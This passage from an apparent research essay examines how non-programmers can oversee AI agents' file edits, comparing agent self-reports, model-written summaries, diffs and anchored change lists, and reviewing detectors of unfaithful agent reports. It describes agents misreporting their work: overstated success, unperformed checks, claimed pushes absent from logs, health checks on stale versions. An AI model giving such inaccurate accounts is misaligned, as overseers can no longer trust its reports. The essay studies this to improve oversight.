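These are accounts of habits, and Dhanorkar and colleagues didn't measure how many errors people missed by using these shortcuts. They expect less experienced users to find oversight harder. That seems likely for long or technical work, but one of the developers' main difficulties was reading code that somebody else had written. The organiser may have less of that difficulty, having built the budget and knowing most of its contents. Developers also complained that whenever an agent fixed a fault, they had to review everything again in case it had changed something else. A diff against the last version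 they had checked would limit that review to the new changes.

Software practitioners in *Let the Agent Do It?* (2026) skipped or gave up on the reasoning that agents displayed because it took too much time or attention. One said that following it closely turned a user into "more of a maintainer of AI". *Babysitting AI Agents* (2026), which draws on users' accounts of failures, concludes that showing people action traces and file changes doesn't ensure that they oversee the work effectively.

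People who find diffs of ordinary prose useful may still accept changes without looking at them closely. *TreeWriter* (2026) describes a tool for writing long documents with AI help that highlights the AI's changes and asks for confirmation before applying them. One participant said the highlights reduced the time and effort of comparing versions. Another, who was using a simpler editor as a baseline, asked whether an external diff tool was allowed. Yet many participants said they often accepted the AI's suggestions without looking closely.

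### Errors that announce themselves

*Looks Fine to Me* (Dissanayake, Weerasinghe and colleagues, 2026) compared errors that people could see with errors they had to look for. In the experiment, 36 people worked on Python programming tasks with an agent. Its code was sometimes correct, sometimes had a fault that made an automatic check fail, and sometimes had a fault that passed the checks. Participants readily identified the faults that failed a check but often missed those that passed, while remaining highly confident.

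Many of the readers who missed the fault had run generic checks that could not have exposed it, or had found evidence of it but misread it. In the budget, adding up the five costs would be a generic check, and the total of 14,750 would pass. Changing one cost to see whether the total moves would expose the missing formula, but the organiser would need a reason to try it. The diff's entry for c3 provides that reason, while a summary that says "refreshed the total" makes the test seem unnecessary.

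The researchers had first interviewed 12 regular AI users, including students and working professionals. Several said they checked less after repeated success or under time pressure. One said that an AI citing an article that didn't exist "snapped me out of it". Nothing similar would alert the organiser to the wrong deposit date until the printer asked about the payment or the organiser paid it two months early.

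A plan that the user approves in advance may prevent some errors, but it can't reveal ones that arise during the work. In *Comparing Human Oversight Strategies for Computer-Use Agents*, Chen, Zhang and colleagues (2026) had 48 participants supervise agents on live websites under four oversight strategies. Strategies built around a plan were associated with fewer problematic actions, but they were less effective at helping people intervene once such an action became visible. Intervention depended partly on whether people could tell that a particular moment called for their judgement. The organiser could have approved "sort the suppliers by cost" without knowing that the software was about to reinterpret a date.

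### A better display and more confidence

*Overseeing Agents Without Constant Oversight* (Grunde-McLaughlin, Mozannar and colleagues, 2026) measured whether a better display helps people find errors. Each of its three studies had 12 participants, all employees of a large technology firm. The agent, Magentic-UI, browsed the web and showed its steps in a running trace of text, summaries and screenshots.

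In the first study, participants used the agent to order a pizza, collect recipes and compare aquarium prices. They found the trace long and repetitive. Of the 31 completed attempts, 16 ended with an incorrect result. One participant added two side dishes to the pizza order. The trace listed three items in the cart, and the participant believed it, but the cart held only two. Comparing the cart before and after would have shown that an item was missing.

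The second study tested three shorter displays. A flowchart showed the agent's steps, a short text linked its claims to screenshots, and a specification listed the task's requirements and the agent's assumptions. When the agent's answer was wrong, people recognized the error 39% of the time with the flowchart, 52% with the linked text and 65% with the specification. Each display came with different tasks, which may account for some of the difference. Participants who accepted wrong answers often said the agent's process seemed reasonable. A message that lists updating, refreshing, sorting and checking may persuade readers for the same reason.

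For the third study, the researchers combined the specification with the full trace and linked the two. Twelve new participants judged eight answers, half of which were wrong, using this display for four and the original for the other four.

| | Original display | New display |
|---|---|---|
| Correct judgements | 72.9% | 77.1% |
| Wrong answers accepted | 11 of 24 | 11 of 24 |
| Average time per answer | 233 seconds | 221 seconds |
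| Average time to reject a wrong answer | 271 seconds | 230 seconds |
| Average confidence, from 1 to 7 | 4.17 | 4.60 |
| Average confidence when accepting a wrong answer | 3.64 | 4.82 |

The counts of accepted wrong answers, calculated from the paper's averages, show that the small rise in accuracy came entirely from correct answers, two of which participants had rejected with the original display. The new display didn't reduce the number of wrong answers people accepted, but it made them more confident when they accepted one. With so few participants, all of these differences are imprecise.

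The display marked completed requirements with green ticks, and Grunde-McLaughlin and colleagues suspect these may have added to the false confidence. When the agent wrongly reported in its trace that it had met a requirement, the display still showed a tick. A tidy display based on an agent's own report can therefore make the agent's mistakes more convincing.

Preference was a poor guide too. In the second study, participants ranked the full trace last for overall preference but first for helping them check an answer. An office product that chose its reports based on user preference could easily choose one that hides mistakes.

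### Text that reads well

People are more likely to finish a summary that is easy to read, but they may also be less likely to question it. Virk and Liu cite *Does the whole exceed its parts?* (Bansal, Wu and colleagues, 2021) for the finding that explanations, even incorrect ones, make people rely more on an AI's recommendations.

*Accepted with Minor Revisions* (2025) provides indirect evidence about fluency. Researchers asked authors to revise scientific abstracts, some written by AI. The authors made substantially fewer edits to the AI's abstracts, mainly because of properties of the text such as readability. Their trust in AI and experience with it made little difference. They were also more confident in their edits to the AI's text when they didn't know who had written it. Unlike the average author, those with doctorates edited the AI's abstracts more, which suggests that expertise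 may counteract the effect of smooth prose.

*How AI Writing Assistance Distorts Perceptions of AI Users and Their Opinions* (2026) describes another experiment, in which people had to edit an AI-written paragraph until it reflected their own opinion. They edited much less often and made much smaller changes than the researchers expected, so the researchers changed their analysis to record only whether a writer had made any edits.

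A good text needs fewer edits, so neither result proves that people overlooked errors. To separate fluency from quality, a study would need summaries that have the same facts and mistakes but differ in polish. For the budget, one group might read "The total has been refreshed to reflect the new catering cost" and another "Total: refreshed, 14,750". Both misdescribe c3, so any difference in how many people questioned them would come from the wording.

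### The missing comparison

| Study | Participants | What they checked | What the researchers measured |
|---|---|---|---|
| Virk and Liu | 10, then 18 marketing and sales staff | Plain accounts of data analyses | Flaws found |
| Catalan and colleagues | 4 software engineers | An agent's script and workbook | Attention, recall and understanding |
| Dhanorkar and colleagues | 17 developers | Agents' work in their own jobs | Habits described in interviews |
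| Dissanayake and colleagues | 36 people doing programming tasks | Code with visible or silent faults | Faults found, behaviour and confidence |
| Chen and colleagues | 48 people | Agents' actions on live websites | Problematic actions, intervention and trust |
| Grunde-McLaughlin and colleagues | 12 technology employees per study | Traces and shorter displays | Accuracy, time, confidence and preference |

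None of these studies measured whether people without technical training catch more errors with a model-written summary or with a diff of the same edited file. Such an experiment may exist, but it is hard to find.

Some other studies share parts of this design. *TEN* (2025) had 21 spreadsheet users find and correct errors in AI-generated tables, but it compared ways of generating the tables. *HANSEL* (2026) had 14 people check a web agent and compared interactive evidence with an ordinary answer and source links. Kraishan and Jitkajornwanich gave agents' reports to a language model, which could reconstruct only about a fifth of the action log. This result estimates how much information the reports contain, not what a person would learn from them.

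A decisive experiment would recruit people who keep budgets, schedules or customer records and have never worked as programmers. Each would first study a short brief with the facts the file's real owner would know, such as when each deposit is due. They would then review a file an agent had edited, mark anything that looked wrong, and either approve the file or send it back.

Researchers would assign people at random to one of five groups. All could open the edited file, and four groups would also get an account of the changes:

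- the agent's self-report
- a summary that a model had written from the diff
- the diff itself, with rows matched by key
- template sentences for the same entries

The group given only the file would show how much the other accounts help. Template sentences are as complete as the diff and as free of notation as the summary, so including them would separate the effect of plain language from the effect of leaving things out.

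The summaries should come from real models, with their omissions and misdescriptions left in. Using hand-corrected summaries, as in Virk and Liu's surveys, would test something different. Some files should contain no mistakes, so that people who reject everything don't appear to be good at finding errors. The mistakes should include a wrong fact that the brief contradicts, like c4, and a technical fault, like c3. The number of changes should vary, perhaps from four to 400, since a diff that works well for a small budget may go unread for a large one.

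The main result would be the share of harmful changes that each group caught, and the secondary results would be false alarms, time and confidence. Recording which parts people opened would show whether they missed an error because they never reached it or because they read it and saw nothing wrong. For the summary group, the researchers should report results separately for errors that the summary described accurately, misdescribed or omitted.

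The studies so far are too small to settle this. If 50% of one group and 70% of another caught a planted error, with one error per person, researchers would need about 93 people in each group for an 80% chance of detecting that difference at the usual 5% significance level. Five groups would require about 465 people, not counting any extra people needed to compare short files with long ones.

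## Summaries that tie each sentence to a computed change

A product can give the organiser both a summary and a diff, although the experiment would treat them as alternatives. Software computes and numbers the changes, and a language model includes those numbers in the sentences it writes. The organiser can click a number to see the change. The software also lists every change whose number the model didn't use, so changes left out of the summary still appear on the page.

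### From four changes to a summary

Software compares the two versions of the budget, matching rows by supplier name, and gives the model a numbered list of the changes. Each entry has an "old" field and a "new" field.

| Number | Type of change | Place | old | new |
|---|---|---|---|---|
| c1 | Value changed | Catering, cost | 4,200 | 4,650 |
| c2 | Rows reordered | Suppliers | supplier name | cost, highest first |
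| c3 | Formula replaced by typed number | Total | =SUM(B2:B6) | 14,750 |
| c4 | Value changed | Printing, deposit date | 3 May | 5 March |

The instructions tell the model to group related changes and write one sentence for each group, attaching the number of every change the sentence describes. Where a sentence needs a value from the budget, the model has to write the name of the field instead.

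| Model's sentence | Anchors |
|---|---|
| Catering's cost went from {c1.old} to {c1.new}. | c1 |
| The suppliers are now in order of {c2.new}. | c2 |
| The total is now the typed number {c3.new} and will no longer update. | c3 |

Software checks the anchors against the list. The list stops at c4, so if the model had attached c5 to a sentence, the check would fail and the software would ask for a new sentence. A sentence with no anchor also fails. This rule excludes claims about the process, such as "checked the deposit dates", although a product could print them separately as the agent's own account.

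Next, software replaces each field name with its value. The model never types 4,650, so it can't mistype it. Software can enforce this by rejecting any sentence that contains a figure or date the model typed itself. The model could still swap the two fields and report that catering went from 4,650 to 4,200. A single field that always prints the old value followed by the new one would prevent that.

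The anchors then become links. The link for c1 opens the Catering row before and after the change. The link for c3 has to show the contents of the total cell, not just the displayed figures. Both views should come from the saved states. Otherwise, a colleague's later edit could appear beside a sentence the model wrote before that edit. *Soei* (2026), a design for recording the work of several programming agents, proposes identifying each file by a digest, a short code computed from its contents. If a change summary stored the digests of both states, software could warn the organiser that the budget had since changed.

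Finally, software takes the full list and removes the numbers the model used. Only c4 is left, and a template puts it into words to complete the summary.

> Catering's cost went from 4,200 to 4,650. (c1)
>
> The suppliers are now in order of cost, highest first. (c2)
>
> The total is now the typed number 14,750 and will no longer update. (c3)
>
> Other changes
>
> Printing: deposit date changed from 3 May to 5 March. (c4)

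In a plain list of template sentences, the printer's date would be one of four lines. Here it has its own heading, but "Other changes" might suggest leftovers that nobody needs to read. "Not described above" would be more neutral.

The list of other changes won't always be this short. GPT-4 left out about a fifth of the edits in Ruan and colleagues' test, and at that rate about 190 entries from a 900-entry diff would fall under the heading. Software could merge similar entries or put risky types first, but the organiser would again have to read a long list.

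### What the checks catch

This table shows what would happen to different faults if the model introduced them into the summary of the budget.

| Fault | Example | Result |
|---|---|---|
| Omission | No sentence mentions c4 | Software lists c4 under "Other changes" |
| Invented change without an anchor | "Removed a duplicate supplier" | Software rejects the sentence |
| Invented change with a real anchor | "Removed a duplicate supplier", with c2 | The sentence passes |
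| Mistyped value | "Catering now costs 4,560" | Software rejects the typed figure |
| Misdescription | "Refreshed the total", with c3 | The sentence passes |
| Process claim | "Checked the deposit dates" | Software rejects the sentence or prints it separately |

*From Agent Traces to Trust* (2026), a survey of ways to trace the evidence behind agents' claims, warns against confusing a citation's presence, the source's relevance, and the source's support for the claim. It also treats contradiction and omitted evidence as separate conditions. Comparing two lists of numbers is enough to find missing anchors and omitted changes, but deciding whether c3 supports "refreshed the total" requires a person or another model to understand the sentence.

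### Letting software fill in the values

*Towards Verifiable Text Generation with Symbolic References* (Torroba Hennigen, Shen and colleagues, 2023) tested this way of inserting values, called SymGen. A model receives structured data, such as the statistics of a basketball game, and writes a report with field names in place of the numbers. Software fills in the numbers, and readers can point at a number to see which field it came from. The model can also write a calculation for the software to carry out, such as adding the scores of two quarters. In the budget, the software would subtract c1.old from c1.new to get the increase of 450, without relying on the model's arithmetic.

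The models nearly always chose the right field. Three of the researchers judged the references in reports on 20 games and found 99.77% of them correct for GPT-3.5 and 99.52% for GPT-4. They compared this with searching finished reports for figures that matched the data, which was right only 35.40% and 46.10% of the time, respectively, because the same figure can occur in many fields. If an agent had changed two suppliers' costs to 650, a search for "650" couldn't show which change a sentence referred to.

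Some references named fields that didn't exist. In the tests on basketball reports and short biographies, up to 4% of texts had at least one reference that the software couldn't fill, so it printed "undefined" in its place. A change summary could use the template sentence for that entry instead.

Writing with field names may also make a model leave more out. Torroba Hennigen and colleagues had GPT-3.5 write obituaries from structured data and then answer questions about each person from the text alone. When the model was given two examples, the text lacked the answer to 6.76% of questions if it was written with field names and 5.53% if it was written normally. The difference is small, and a list of unmentioned changes would show the organiser any that the summary left out.

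### When to attach the anchors

In the budget example, the model attaches anchors while it writes. According to *C²-Cite* (2026), a paper on training models to cite their sources, this approach is efficient because it takes one pass, but it depends on the model following the required format precisely.

A product can also attach anchors to finished text. This works with any summary, including the agent's own message to the organiser. A model could match "updated catering to 4,650" to c1, "sorted the suppliers" to c2 and "refreshed the total" to c3. The last phrase, "checked the deposit dates", has the same subject as c4, so a careless match would link the two. The wrong date would then disappear from the list of other changes, and the link would make the claim about checking look better supported.

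*Generation-Time vs. Post-hoc Citation* (Saxena and Gaur, 2025) compares attaching citations during writing with attaching them afterwards, using four sets of questions and sources. Attaching them afterwards gave more of the text a citation, with competitive accuracy, while attaching them during writing favoured precision. This suggests that a system that rejects change-summary sentences without anchors would reject more sentences but make fewer bad matches if it added the anchors during writing.

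The evidence on speed is mixed. Saxena and Gaur found that citing during writing was slower, whereas *C²-Cite* attributes extra computation to the second stage of citing afterwards. A SymGen variant that writes ordinary prose and then converts it to field names uses about twice as many tokens. Speed seems to depend more on the method than on when it adds the citations.

A product can instead fix the groups before the model writes anything. In *Attribute First, then Generate*, Slobodkin, Hirsch and colleagues (2024) split the work into three steps. A model selects passages from the sources, groups them by the sentence they will support, and then writes the sentences one at a time. For each sentence, it focuses on that group's passages and the sentences it has already written. Those passages become the sentence's citation, so nobody has to match passages to sentences later.

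Slobodkin and colleagues compared their method with asking a model to write text and citations together. For question answering, their method reduced the average cited text per sentence from 2,153 tokens to 65, and the share of sentences that an automatic check judged supported rose from 49.8% to 78.7%. For summaries of several news articles, the cited text fell from 844 tokens to 93, but the share of supported sentences also fell, from 88.7% to 79.5%. They report that the shorter citations cut fact-checking effort by more than half.

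Computed changes suit this approach because they are already short. A change summary can also skip the selection step and require every change number to appear in exactly one group. Software can check this before the model writes the summary, and if the model left out c4, it would have to add it. Separate groups make it harder for the model to mix up details, but they can also cause it to leave out connections between changes. If c1 and c3 are in different groups, the sentence about the total may not mention that catering went up.

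### Readers with and without links

Kambhamettu, Flores and Head (2024), in *Traceable Text*, tested links with people who resemble the organiser more than programmers do. They recruited 21 people, 16 of them from a university's patient and family advisory council. The median age was 60, and seven were retired. The participants read doctors' notes about patients, along with summaries by GPT-4. In the linked version, pointing at a phrase in the summary highlighted the matching passage in the note.

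Each participant answered eight questions, half with links and half without. Four questions were about summaries that contained GPT-4's own errors, and the other four were about summaries that doctors had checked. Every question had five options, and participants had to select all the correct ones, so a random guess would succeed about 3% of the time. One person didn't finish, which left 20 participants.

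| | With links | Without links |
|---|---|---|
| Correct answers, summaries with errors | 70% | 12.5% |
| Correct answers, checked summaries | 90% | 75% |
| Average time per question, all summaries | 1.4 minutes | 2.5 minutes |

For the summaries with errors, 28 of 40 answers were correct with links and 5 of 40 without. This difference is very large, though the study was small and its statistical test treated two answers from the same person as independent. For checked summaries, the difference was not statistically significant. Links did not significantly affect people's confidence or how hard they found the questions.

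Torroba Hennigen and colleagues found that people were equally likely to spot errors in basketball reports with and without links from the figures to their source fields. With links, they took 20% less time and felt 5% more confident. The study asked 60 people recruited online to judge whether reports agreed with a table of statistics. Each person read four reports, two of which had links. The researchers created errors by replacing a correct reference with one to a different field whose value was no more than two away.

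The tasks may explain why the results differ. Kambhamettu and colleagues asked questions whose answers depended on a passage that the summary had got wrong, so participants had a reason to look it up. In the basketball study, people had to search a whole report for an error that might not be there. If this explanation is right, links mostly help readers who already have a question. The organiser has no reason to wonder about the printer's deposit, so listing c4 separately would probably help more than linking to it.

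Traceable Text also links the doctor's note back to the summary. A reader can hold down a key to highlight every passage of the note that the summary covers. In a spreadsheet, the same feature could use one colour for changed cells that the summary covers and another for those it omits.

### Links to an agent's actions

Several systems from 2026 link an agent's claims to a record of its work. *LEDGER* (Kim, Miao and Liu, 2026) does this for an agent that writes code and analyses data. Its software runs alongside the agent and saves its messages, commands and results. A model then groups these records into steps and draws connections between them, for example that a command produced a file, that a test checked it, or that a result supports a claim in the final report. A reviewer can follow these connections from a claim back to the original records.

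LEDGER links mainly to logged actions. It can also link to files and patches (saved edits to a file), but it recovers these from the agent's commands and their results, not by comparing the saved states before and after the work. If the spreadsheet software had turned 3/5 into 5 March, the organiser could follow the link to the logged command and still not see the wrong date.

But a log can show things that a diff can't. In one of Kim and colleagues' two examples, an agent added a function to a code library and its tests passed. The agent then checked how similar functions treated missing items, added a safeguard and tested again. The final diff contained only the finished function, while LEDGER showed both stages and which test had checked which behaviour. Similar links could connect the claim "checked the deposit dates" to the command that read the date column, or show that no such command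 existed.

Kim and colleagues warn that the connections can be incomplete, unstable or wrong because a model infers them, so the interface keeps the underlying records visible. The researchers describe the two examples in detail but did not test LEDGER with users.

In *TRACER*, Yu, Jia and colleagues (2026) trained a model to write each sentence together with its evidence. The model answers questions about images, using tools that read text in a picture or search the web. For each sentence, it records which tool call it relied on, which part of the result it used, and whether the sentence quotes that result, condenses it or draws an inference from it. A checker then tests whether the call exists, whether the cited evidence is genuine, and whether it supports the sentence in the way recorded.

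During the final stage of training, one bad record canceled the reward for an otherwise correct answer. Traceability accuracy, which measures whether the records are valid, rose from 77.53% before this stage to 93.61% after it. When the researchers removed the strict rule and kept the rest of the training, accuracy still reached 91.67%, so the rule accounts for little of the gain. A language model did some of the checking, and Yu and colleagues acknowledge that the model may be biased.

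TRACER links to logged tool results rather than changed state, because its agent answers questions without editing any files. Its labels would still be useful in a change summary, where they could show the organiser that the new cost of catering is quoted from the diff and that "will no longer update" is an inference.

*HANSEL* links a web agent's answer to the pages the agent visited. A model picks the relevant pages from the log, and software replays the agent's searches and filters to show each page as the agent left it. On 96 tasks, 80.2% of the pages the model picked were relevant, and it found 86.3% of all the relevant pages. The links again rely on logged actions, even though the user sees a working web page. Because that page is live, its contents may have changed since the agent's visit, which can't happen with a saved before state.

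The 14 participants in HANSEL's user study took an average of 130 seconds to reach a correct answer with HANSEL and 168 seconds with ordinary source links. They answered correctly 82.1% of the time with HANSEL and 75.0% with source links, a difference that was not statistically significant. Their confidence rose much more clearly, from 4.82 with source links to 6.05 with HANSEL on a seven-point scale. When the agent's answer was wrong, participants using HANSEL still failed to give the right one about a third of the time.

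### Tracked changes in legal software

Products for lawyers already combine plain explanations with the location of each change. LawVu's *Summarize changes* describes a tool that can summarise the tracked changes in a Word document or compare two versions. Word has already recorded the tracked insertions and deletions, so the model doesn't have to find them. Word doesn't record edits made with tracking turned off, which is a reason to compare the versions instead.

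The tool produces a table in which each row lists the affected clause or section, an explanation of the change with a reference to its exact location, and a type, such as "Typo" or "Financial terms". Colours mark each topic as very important, less important or unimportant. Users can list every change separately, group similar ones into small clusters, or combine them into broad groups.

CoCounsel, Thomson Reuters' legal assistant, has a similar feature. It takes a redline (a document with its edits marked) and lists each change with its location, a risk rating and an assessment. Like LawVu's table, the list directs the reader to changed text in the document, not to a log of what an agent did.

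These tables follow much of the anchored design, but neither company describes a separate list of the changes its table leaves out. LawVu lets users add instructions, and one of its examples is to ignore cosmetic edits such as punctuation. A comma can affect the meaning of a contract, so a lawyer might want to know which edits the model treated as cosmetic. Numbering the tracked changes and listing the numbers missing from the table would show this.

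### A correct link under a wrong sentence

Suppose the model writes "The total was refreshed to 14,750" and attaches c3. The value is genuine and the link opens the right cell, but "refreshed" misdescribes the change. The organiser could discover this only by opening the before-and-after view and understanding what the formula did. Torroba Hennigen and colleagues recognise the same limit in SymGen, where the references can be accurate while the words around them are wrong.

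The problem is common in a related task. Zhang, Chen and colleagues (2026), in *Verifiable by Construction*, had 14 models answer 222 medical questions from official guidelines and attach an exact quotation to every claim. Claude Opus 5 attached a genuine quotation to 98.0% of its claims, but the quotations fully supported only 37.1% of them, according to a judge model. GPT-5 mini had the highest rate of full support, at 78.3%.

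Most of Claude Opus 5's other claims had partial support. When the researchers searched the same guidelines for better quotations, they found full support for 85.1% of its claims. So the usual fault was a quotation too narrow for the sentence. A computed change has fixed contents, so a model can't quote too little of it, and change summaries might have better results. But a sentence can still include details that its anchors don't support. For example, c1 only partly supports "Catering's cost went up after the supplier sent a new quote", because the diff contains no supplier quote.

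Links that a model adds afterwards can also be wrong. Doctors checked 159 of the links in Traceable Text and judged 129 completely correct. Another 18 differed slightly in meaning from the source, and 12 were incorrect. Kambhamettu and colleagues warn that an incorrect link could make readers trust a claim more than they should.

A partial remedy is to use fixed wording where a poor choice of words would matter most. Software could use the template sentence whenever a typed number replaces a formula, and let the model write freely about ordinary changes to values. The organiser would then see the consequence of c3 in the template's words. This works only for kinds of change that someone has identified as risky, so it wouldn't help with c4.

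### One harmful change in a large group

Suppose an agent adds country codes to 300 customers' phone numbers and also changes a digit in one of them. The model writes "Added country codes to 300 phone numbers" and attaches the anchors c1 to c300. Every anchor is real and every change has a sentence, so the list of other changes is empty. If the model had left the altered number out of the group, the summary would have been less complete, but software would have listed that change on its own line, where the error would be easier to find.

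The link doesn't help much either, since it opens 300 pairs of phone numbers. Grouping just a few changes can cause the same problem. For example, "Updated the costs, dates and total", linked to c1, c3 and c4, would cover the wrong deposit date but give the organiser no reason to check it.

Rules like those that merge template sentences could also check the model's groups. For the phone numbers, software could remove the country codes, compare the remaining digits with the old ones, and move the number whose digits changed to the list of other changes. But many edits don't follow a pattern that a rule can check. If the agent rewrote 300 product descriptions to make them friendlier, no simple rule could pick out the one that now promises a longer guarantee.

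A stricter product could group changes only if they are of the same type and in the same column. This would separate the catering cost, the total and the printer's date, but it would also make the summary longer, which grouping is meant to avoid. LawVu's grouping settings let users make this choice, but they have to make it before they know whether a group contains anything harmful.

### Links that nobody opens

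The studies of links probably overestimate how often people would use them at work. HANSEL's participants opened the evidence pages in all 56 of their trials with it, but they knew a researcher was watching and had been told to submit correct answers. Even then, some checked only that the agent had taken the expected steps, without examining whether those steps were right.

In the medical study, participants also read their own notes with fewer instructions. Six read the summary first and used links to return to the details, and three of these followed every link. Three participants found links less useful when the phrase in the summary nearly matched the one in the note. The organiser might also find a link to the old and new catering costs less useful when the sentence already gives both.

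For short changes, the most useful evidence belongs in the sentence itself. "Printing: deposit date changed from 3 May to 5 March" tells the organiser everything the link would show about c4. The before-and-after view matters more for changes that don't fit in a sentence, such as a rewritten clause or a group of 300 edits. These also take the most time to check.

The paper on HANSEL suggests prompting users to inspect particular parts of the evidence before they accept an answer. In the budget, the software could automatically open the view of c3 and ask the organiser to confirm that the total should no longer be a formula. To do the same for c4, it would need a reason to single out that date, such as the organiser's request that the dates not be changed. If the software asked for confirmation of every change, people would soon start confirming changes without reading them.

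## Checking a summary against the computed changes

People often don't open links, so a product should check as much of a summary as it can before the organiser reads it. A check needs evidence that could show a statement to be false. The diff provides that evidence for some statements, but others need a different record.

### Matching statements to evidence

The first and third statements in this table come from the agent's message about the budget. The others are invented.

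| Statement | Kind | What can test it |
|---|---|---|
| "Updated catering to 4,650" | Claimed change | The diff, where c1 confirms it |
| "Left everything else alone" | Claim that nothing changed | The diff, where c3 and c4 refute it |
| "Checked the deposit dates" | Process claim | The action log, which may show that the agent read the dates |
| "The dates are all correct" | Outcome | A record of the check that established it, or the printer's invoice |
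| "Catering went up because the supplier raised its prices" | Reason | Neither the diff nor the log, but perhaps an email from the caterer |

Kraishan and Jitkajornwanich had a language model sort 20,641 claims from agents' reports into similar groups. About 63% described an action, 32% an outcome and 5% something the agent had not done. They treated a claim that the agent had not done something as supported if the log showed no action on the file in question. For the budget, the diff is a safer test, because the log might not show what changed the printer's date.

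Claims about outcomes are harder to check because the log has to contain the evidence for them. In one session, the agent reported pushing its changes to the shared copy of a project. The log contained some edits and two commands that display the state of the files, but no push. Other reports listed 39 modified files or 62 new tests, although the logs contained only a handful of edits. A reader could check the number of modified files against a diff, which lists each one.

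The software also has to confirm that the summary and the diff cover the same two states. Otherwise, a summary of today's budget could pass a check against yesterday's diff. Yang and colleagues describe a similar error, in which an agent reported its fix to a live service as "deployed and healthy" based on a real health check of an older version without the fix.

### Counting the changes a summary mentions

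Coverage, the share of computed changes that a summary mentions, is the simplest check on claimed changes. The agent's message covers three of the four changes, and software can also identify the missing one, c4.

Coverage gives the printer's date and the order of the rows equal weight. A weighted version assigns each change its own weight, then divides the weight of the changes mentioned by the total weight of all the changes. For example, c1 and c2 could each have a weight of 1, because the organiser requested them and can easily check them, while c3 and c4 could each have a weight of 5.

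Weighted coverage = (1 + 1 + 5) / (1 + 1 + 5 + 5) = 7/12, or about 58%

A message that mentioned the date but left out the sort would also have an ordinary coverage of 3/4. Its weighted coverage would be 11/12, which better reflects how much more useful it is.

The agent gets full credit on both scores for "refreshed the total", although the phrase misdescribes c3. *Can AI Agents Synthesize Scientific Conclusions in Health?* (2026) scores AI-written medical conclusions on factual recall, which is how many facts from the source appear in the text, and factual precision, which is how many facts in the text the source supports. Coverage is a kind of recall, so it doesn't measure accuracy. Only two of the three statements about changes in the agent's message are accurate.

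A rule based on the type of change can catch the third. When a typed number replaces a formula, software can require the matching sentence to mention that the formula was removed. A simple check for the word "formula" would reject "refreshed the total" but accept "refreshed the total's formula", which doesn't mention the removal either, so the template sentence is safer.

Coverage catches c4 and the rule catches c3. Neither check needs a language model if the summary already has anchors.

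### Who sets the weights

The score depends heavily on the weights. This table scores the agent's message three times, with c1 and c2 always at 1.

| Weight of c3 | Weight of c4 | Weighted coverage |
|---|---|---|
| 5 | 5 | 7/12 (58%) |
| 5 | 1 | 7/8 (88%) |
| 1 | 5 | 3/8 (38%) |

A software company could set default weights by type of change, much like Hunt's risk levels for spreadsheets. These defaults would probably give c3 a high weight and c4 a low one, which produces the most flattering score in the table. A company that publishes its product's scores also has a reason to choose weights that favor it.

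The model that wrote the summary is also a poor choice for weighting the changes. If it left out the date because it treated the change as minor, it would probably give the change a low weight for the same reason.

The organiser knows that a wrong payment date matters, but may not think of it until something goes wrong. A setting such as "always tell me about changed dates" would be easier to use than a list of numbers. Another option is to give more weight to changes that nobody requested, which would raise both c3 and c4. This requires deciding what the request covered, which is easy when the request is to change one cost and sort the rows, but much harder when it is to "tidy up the budget".

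In a long diff, weighted coverage can hide a serious omission even when the weights are sensible. If a summary covers 899 changes with a weight of 1 and leaves out one with a weight of 5, its weighted coverage is still 899/904, or 99.4%. *CodeFuse-CommitEval* (Zhang, Liu and colleagues, 2025) describes a real case of a similar omission from 2018. The message for an update to event-stream, a widely used software library, described routine work, but the update also added an outside component with hidden code for stealing the keys to Bitcoin wallets. Nobody noticed for several months. An average is the wrong test for such a change, so a product could instead require every heavily weighted change to appear in the summary, whatever the overall score.

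### Asking a model whether the words fit

Existing rules don't cover most misdescriptions. To find these, a product can give another language model a summary sentence and its computed changes and ask whether they agree.

Zhang and colleagues tested this on programmers' commit messages. They had Claude Sonnet 4 rewrite real messages to introduce one of seven kinds of error. After filtering out unsuitable examples, they had 19,967 faulty messages and 32,160 accurate ones. Six openly available models then judged whether each message was consistent with its diff. For four kinds of error, the table shows how many the two strongest models caught with a plain prompt and gives invented equivalents for the budget.

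| Planted error | Equivalent in the budget | gpt-oss-20B | Kimi K2 |
|---|---|---|---|
| A change that never happened | "Removed a duplicate supplier" | 95.8% | 94.3% |
| Significant changes left out | No mention of c4 | 81.3% | 84.7% |
| Wrong operation, such as "add" for "remove" | "Reduced catering's cost" | 75.4% | 82.3% |
| Wrong purpose | "Moved the printer's deposit to get a discount" | 52.2% | 67.4% |

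The models were worst at detecting when a message gave the wrong purpose for a change, as one would expect, since a diff often doesn't show the purpose. In one example, a programmer removed a debugging line because it could cause a fault, but the diff didn't include that reason. The altered message claimed that the removal improved monitoring, and gpt-oss-20B accepted it with all four kinds of prompt that the researchers tried.

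The rate of false alarms is less clear because two labels in the paper appear to be swapped. gpt-oss-20B's detection rates, weighted by the number of messages of each kind, average 79.9%, but the paper gives that figure as the share of accurate messages the model accepted. If the labels are swapped, the model caught about 80% of the faulty messages and wrongly flagged about 11% of the accurate ones. On the same reading, asking Kimi K2 to reason step by step raised its detection of wrong purposes from 67% to 82%, but its false alarms also rose, from 17% to 22% of accurate messages.

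These conditions are fairly easy because the diffs averaged only 36 lines and a model had planted the errors. Genuine errors may be subtler. The figure for omissions comes from only 176 messages. Models that checked clinical notes did little better than chance at noticing missing facts, so software should check for omissions without a model wherever it can find them by counting.

### A detector that reads the agent's records

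Yang and colleagues built FaithDetector, a checker for agents' reports that uses the model GPT-6 Astra. It receives the complete report and the preceding conversation and tool records. It picks out each checkable claim, compares it with the records and returns a verdict with evidence and reasons. Its instructions are based on the kinds of unfaithful claim that the researchers had already identified, such as overstated success and evidence from the wrong version.

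For comparison, they gave the same model the same material and asked, "Can you find any unfaithful claims in the report?" They scored both methods on 2,356 claims, using their own annotations as the correct answers. Precision is the share of flagged claims that were unfaithful, and recall is the share of unfaithful claims that the method flagged.

| | Plain request | FaithDetector |
|---|---|---|
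| Precision | 78.75% | 90.93% |
| Recall | 59.71% | 86.98% |
| Of 100 unfaithful claims, number caught | About 60 | About 87 |
| Of 100 unfaithful claims, number that pass | About 40 | About 13 |
| False alarms raised along the way | About 16 | About 9 |

The last three rows are calculated from the first two. If FaithDetector catches 87 unfaithful claims and these make up 90.93% of its flags, it has raised about 96 flags, nine of them false.

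The number of false alarms also depends on how common unfaithful claims are. The published scores imply that about one claim in five was unfaithful in this test. FaithDetector wrongly flagged 2.24% of faithful claims. If only one claim in 20 were unfaithful, there would be 1,900 faithful claims for every 100 unfaithful ones. The same error rate would then produce about 43 false alarms instead of nine, and a third of the flags would be wrong.

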